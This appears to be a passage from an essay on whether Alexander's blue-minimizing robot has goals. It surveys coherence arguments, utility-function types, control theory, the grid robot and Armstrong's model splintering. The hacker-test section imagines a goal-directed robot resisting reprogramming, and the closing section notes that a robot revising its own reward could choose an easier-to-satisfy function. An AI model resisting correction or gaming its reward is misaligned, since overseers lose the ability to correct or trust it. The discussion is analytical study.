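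The best-known result of this kind is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. Most of these axioms concern probabilities. Shah points out that in a world without chance, the axioms require only that the agent's preferences be transitive. We can easily supply such preferences by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't. A robot that only ever twitches therefore counts as maximising expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, but it doesn't seem to have a goal.

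Shah concludes that coherence arguments alone don't show that an intelligent machine will pursue goals. Showing this would take a further premise, such as that people will want to build machines that pursue goals.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts this argument but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Roughly, Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as pursuing a goal. Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal.

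The blue-minimizing robot raises the same difficulty. Someone who has only watched the robot can best predict it by assuming its goal is to destroy blue objects, but an engineer who has read its program can predict it better without mentioning goals. By contrast, someone who has read the code of a strong chess program still can't work out its next move by hand, and may find "it will try to win" the most useful prediction available. So Fernandez's proposal could still distinguish the chess program from the robot, as long as we ask what a well-informed observer would find useful.

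Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour differently. Whether behaviour is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has, even though an outside observer may be able to interpret any behaviour as coherent. An agent whose preferences conflict will lose things it cares about, which puts pressure on the agent, or on whatever process produces it, to remove the conflict. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour but suggests that coherence may still push agents towards goals.

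Alexander's robot can't respond to such pressure because its program has no instruction for revising itself, but its makers can. If several robots burned out their guns in front of mirrors, Homeland Security would probably order a model that recognises mirrors. After enough such changes, the robots might behave like machines that protect their guns so they can shoot later. The pressure would come from the makers' interest in later shots, so a contractor who earned money by replacing guns wouldn't feel it.

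Grace's argument also requires a way to tell which of an agent's internal features are preferences, and Grace says that this isn't entirely clear. For the robot, the threshold for blue is the only obvious candidate.

A commenter on Shah's post made a similar point about training. If training grades a system by later outcomes, strategies that waste energy by going in circles will score badly, even though some utility function over histories would rank them highest. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained that way, but it is an additional premise, as a reply pointed out. An engineer could instead grade a robot only on whether it fires when it sees blue, and that training would give it no reason to look after its gun.

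### States, observations or actions?

Even if an agent has a preference, we can rarely tell from its behaviour whether it values states of the world, its observations or its actions. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* explains that we can describe any agent by listing what it does given each observation and internal state, and that utility functions of several types can usually produce the same list.

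Suppose a room contains one lamp, and shooting it switches its colour between blue and grey. Alexander's robot fires if the lamp is blue and stops once it is grey. A robot would behave the same way if it wanted the lamp to be grey, if it wanted its camera to report no blue, or if it wanted to try to shoot whenever it saw blue.

The post gives a few exceptions. In one, the world is a single switch that the agent can flip or leave alone. If the agent flips it at every step, it can't value only the state of the switch, because it would stop once the switch was in the position it preferred. Similarly, if an agent can stay in the same internal state but keeps cycling through different ones, it can't value only its internal states.

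An agent that valued only its actions would always choose its favourite one. Alexander's robot fires at blue but not at grey walls, so it doesn't simply like shooting in the way that twitch-bot likes twitching.

These tests depend on two further assumptions. The first is that no two possible courses of events have the same utility. This was the reply to a commenter on the post, who objected that if everything has a utility of 0, every behaviour is optimal, so an indifferent agent could flip the switch forever. The assumption may be plausible for a complicated utility function, but most of the robots considered so far have utilities like 0 and 1, which often tie. The second is that the agent's tastes don't change over time in whatever way would fit its behaviour. Otherwise, Alexander's robot could like shooting exactly when something blue appears.

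Ignorance makes the types even harder to tell apart. If an agent doesn't know that it can fool its own sensors, it may act the same way whether it values the world or its observations. A perception-minimiser that hadn't thought of burning out its camera might keep shooting blue objects, as Alexander's robot does.

### The simplest description

When behaviour fits several types of utility function, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests choosing the simplest description. It draws an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read symbols and move between a limited number of states. Each symbol leads to exactly one next state in a deterministic automaton, but can lead to several in a nondeterministic one.

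Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the deterministic one can need exponentially more states. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states to check whether the tenth-last camera report was blue, while a deterministic one needs 1,024. Both give the same answers, so the machine's behaviour doesn't determine which kind it is. The post recommends calling it nondeterministic if that makes it easier to describe.

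The post then applies this idea to Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. We could say that she cares only about her observations but intensely dislikes observing herself enter the simulation, or that she cares only about her internal states but intensely dislikes the state of having decided to take drugs. Both descriptions can fit what she does, but they need a special exception for each temptation, so it is simpler to say that she cares about the world.

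A preference for fewer blue objects explains what Alexander's robot does only if we add exceptions for the hologram, the lens and the mirror. A preference for seeing less blue needs an exception to explain why the robot doesn't burn out its camera. The myopic preference for trying to shoot at blue needs no exceptions, so it is the best explanation of the three.

Saying that the robot maximises a function that gives 1 for firing at blue still isn't simpler than stating its program, "If the camera reports blue, fire". We can predict when the robot will fire from either description, but the program is more direct.

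A utility function is more useful when one goal replaces many separate rules. Suppose another robot moves through a building with 100 rooms and always takes the shortest route to a blue lamp, wherever someone puts it. A table of its moves would need an entry for each combination of the robot's room and the lamp's room, or 10,000 entries. "It goes to the lamp" replaces the whole table and suggests what the robot will do if someone locks a door, which the table doesn't cover.

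### Would it resist a hacker?

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander proposed a practical test for goals. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would do whatever it could to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make automobiles, because otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-minimizing robot wouldn't shoot someone who walked up to change its program, and it wouldn't remove the inverting lens even if it had an arm.

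Alexander compared the difference between a program and a goal to the one between Newton's and Einstein's theories of mechanics, which give similar answers in most cases but disagree in extreme ones. A program and a goal may likewise predict the same behaviour until someone interferes with the robot. Another commenter suggested that an agent with a goal varies its methods to suit the circumstances and often prepares them in advance. Alexander's robot has only one method of dealing with blue and never prepares it.

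But several robots with clear preferences would also fail the test. A myopic robot wouldn't stop the hacker, because the harm from being reprogrammed comes later. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then might welcome the change. The blue-hating robot would resist a hacker who wanted to stop it from shooting, but not one who wanted to end its program. So failing the test is good evidence against a farsighted goal that the robot understands to be under threat, but not against the modest preference from the thread, which may be myopic.

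A robot could also pass the test without having a goal if its engineers added an instruction to shoot anyone who touches its casing. Alexander could answer that if the hacker then attacked over a network, a robot with a real goal would find a new defence, while one with a list of instructions wouldn't. This seems right, but it makes having a goal a matter of degree, because even a clever robot will fail to foresee some attacks.

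### The thermostat and the candle

Richard Kennaway, who worked on perceptual control theory, thought Alexander's standard for what counts as a goal was too strict. He argued that saying the robot has no goal because it runs a program is like saying it has no goal because it is made of atoms. In his view, a goal is a controlled variable, a quantity that a system keeps close to a reference value by counteracting disturbances.

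For the robot, this quantity is the number of blue objects, and the reference value is zero. When a blue object appears, the number rises above zero, so the robot fires to bring it back down. The robot doesn't need to be aware of this goal or look for better ways to achieve it. Kennaway thought that a science of living things should study simple systems like this before conscious, reflective goals.

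Alexander objected that the program doesn't contain a variable for the number of blue objects. It just responds to a stimulus, firing the laser when the camera detects blue. Kennaway replied that a thermostat also seems to just respond to a stimulus if it is taken out of the room, where one can heat or cool its sensor and watch the switch respond. In the room, the sensor's temperature also depends on what the thermostat does.

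Kennaway also commented that a candle next to the thermostat would leave the rest of the room colder. Someone who recorded only the candle and the room's temperature, without knowing about the thermostat, might conclude that candles chill rooms.

Kennaway's account oddly makes the robot's goal depend on its surroundings. He accepted that the robot is a control system only because shooting at blue objects destroys them in its environment. Another commenter imagined a blue goo that grows by absorbing laser energy. In a room full of it, the same program would produce more blue with every shot. A third commenter pointed out that blue aliens who lived on laser energy might think the robot was an automatic baby feeder. The program is the same in every case, so if the robot has a goal only in some of them, the goal belongs to the robot and its environment together.

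One advantage of the control-theory reading is that we can test it by disturbing different quantities and checking whether the robot restores them. In an ordinary room, the robot destroys a blue box, but with the inverting lens fitted, it destroys yellow boxes and leaves blue ones alone. This suggests it controls its camera's output, just as the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor. If someone jams the gun, the robot does nothing to repair it.

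So under control theory, the robot can have a goal about blue but none about its gun, and such a robot would fire at the mirror. If the beam breaks the gun, the camera will keep detecting blue and the robot can no longer correct this. If the beam breaks the camera, its blue reading may fall to zero permanently.

This is probably the best case for saying that the robot has a goal. But the goal mainly helps us predict what happens in rooms where the robot's shots work. We still need the program to predict what happens at the mirror. Kennaway compared asking whether a failing control system is still a control system to asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table. Alexander agreed that the robot has goals if the word means what he took Kennaway to mean by it. He then restated his claim, saying that these goals are not reflective or independent of context.

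### A robot with the wrong world

Another commenter, Wei Dai, proposed the grid robot, which dislikes blue cells in its model of the world. This robot plans ahead but behaves like Alexander's robot, because it always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will change the cell's colour. Wei Dai asked what the robot actually wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

The grid robot also fires at the mirror, however farsighted it is. As described, its model contains only coloured cells, so it can't represent the condition of its gun. It predicts that the blue cell will change colour and that later shots will still work. Unlike a patient robot that mistakes a mirror for a poster, it couldn't correct its error by watching other robots lose their guns, unless it first got a different kind of model.

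One commenter answered that the robot wants to minimise the number of blue cells according to its current model. This preference predicts what the robot will do, but the commenter admitted that it probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. The robot also wouldn't agree to replace its utility function with one that did.

Another commenter suggested that the robot's preference is about a different world, one that really is a grid, where the robot could be perfectly sensible. This gives the robot a consistent preference, but nothing it shoots in our world would matter to it in itself.

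A third commenter asked why anyone should care what the robot really wants, since the robot doesn't care. The commenter argued that people are different because we can ask them, and someone who learned that the world was very unlike their model of it might choose to defer to a wiser version of themselves. Someone replied with the example of a robot that also says it would defer to a wiser version of itself, then goes back to shooting blue things. If the robot's answer never affects its laser, the answer is no better evidence of what the robot wants than the thoughts of the mind in Alexander's side module.

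*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives another possible explanation, using the example of Alice, who assigns utility to states of a three-dimensional world and then discovers that the world has four dimensions. Her utility function doesn't apply to four-dimensional states, so she may have to reconsider what she values. The post describes her original utility function as conditional on living in a three-dimensional world. Likewise, the grid robot's dislike of blue cells could be conditional on the world being a grid. The robot would then have no preference about real blue objects until it, or someone else, worked out what its utility function should be in a world like ours.

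### Model splintering

In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong considers how a robot might do this for itself. He imagines that the robot learned by reinforcement, with rewards for blasting blue objects in various training scenarios. He suggests that it would then seem to be a utility maximiser designed to minimise blue, though not a well-designed one.

Model splintering happens when the concepts that defined a goal no longer coincide in a new situation or a better model of the world. For example, the robot's camera might have reported blue during training only when a solid blue object was in front of it. With a hologram, the camera reports blue although no solid blue object is there. The training rewards don't determine whether the reading or the object matters, because either would have earned the same score.

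Armstrong proposes that the robot should improve its own reward function as it learns more. He compares the alternative, telling the engineers to design the function better, to telling them to program a friendly AI perfectly. A reinforcement-learning agent wouldn't naturally improve its own reward function, so designers would have to build this in. Armstrong divides the process into seven stages and thinks an AI might be able to carry out all of them, since humans can, at least imperfectly. The AI could learn partly from explicit programming and partly from examples, including examples of humans finding errors in what it had learned.

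At the mirror, such a robot might notice that "blue object" has become ambiguous. The reflection looks blue, but destroying whatever is reflected would mean destroying the robot. Its past rewards may not show whether that should count as a success, so it would have to look for other evidence of what its makers wanted, such as that they also rewarded it for blue objects it destroyed later.

Someone who shares Alexander's view could object that rewards don't turn a robot into a utility maximiser. Training might produce the rule "if the camera reports blue, fire", which would earn full rewards as long as the robot met only ordinary blue objects. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly points out that we can't infer what type of utility function an agent has from the fact that it is optimal for some reward function. Armstrong's proposal partly avoids this objection because he doesn't expect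 ordinary training to be enough. But the robot would still need a standard for deciding which changes to its reward function are improvements. Without one, it could choose a function that was easier to satisfy.

If the robot is judged by what its makers would approve of, its goal depends on theirs. Alexander said much the same of the robot built by Homeland Security, but Armstrong's robot could keep learning from its makers after they had written its program. A later review of *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* describes the post as an idea for a possible approach rather than a well-crafted theory.
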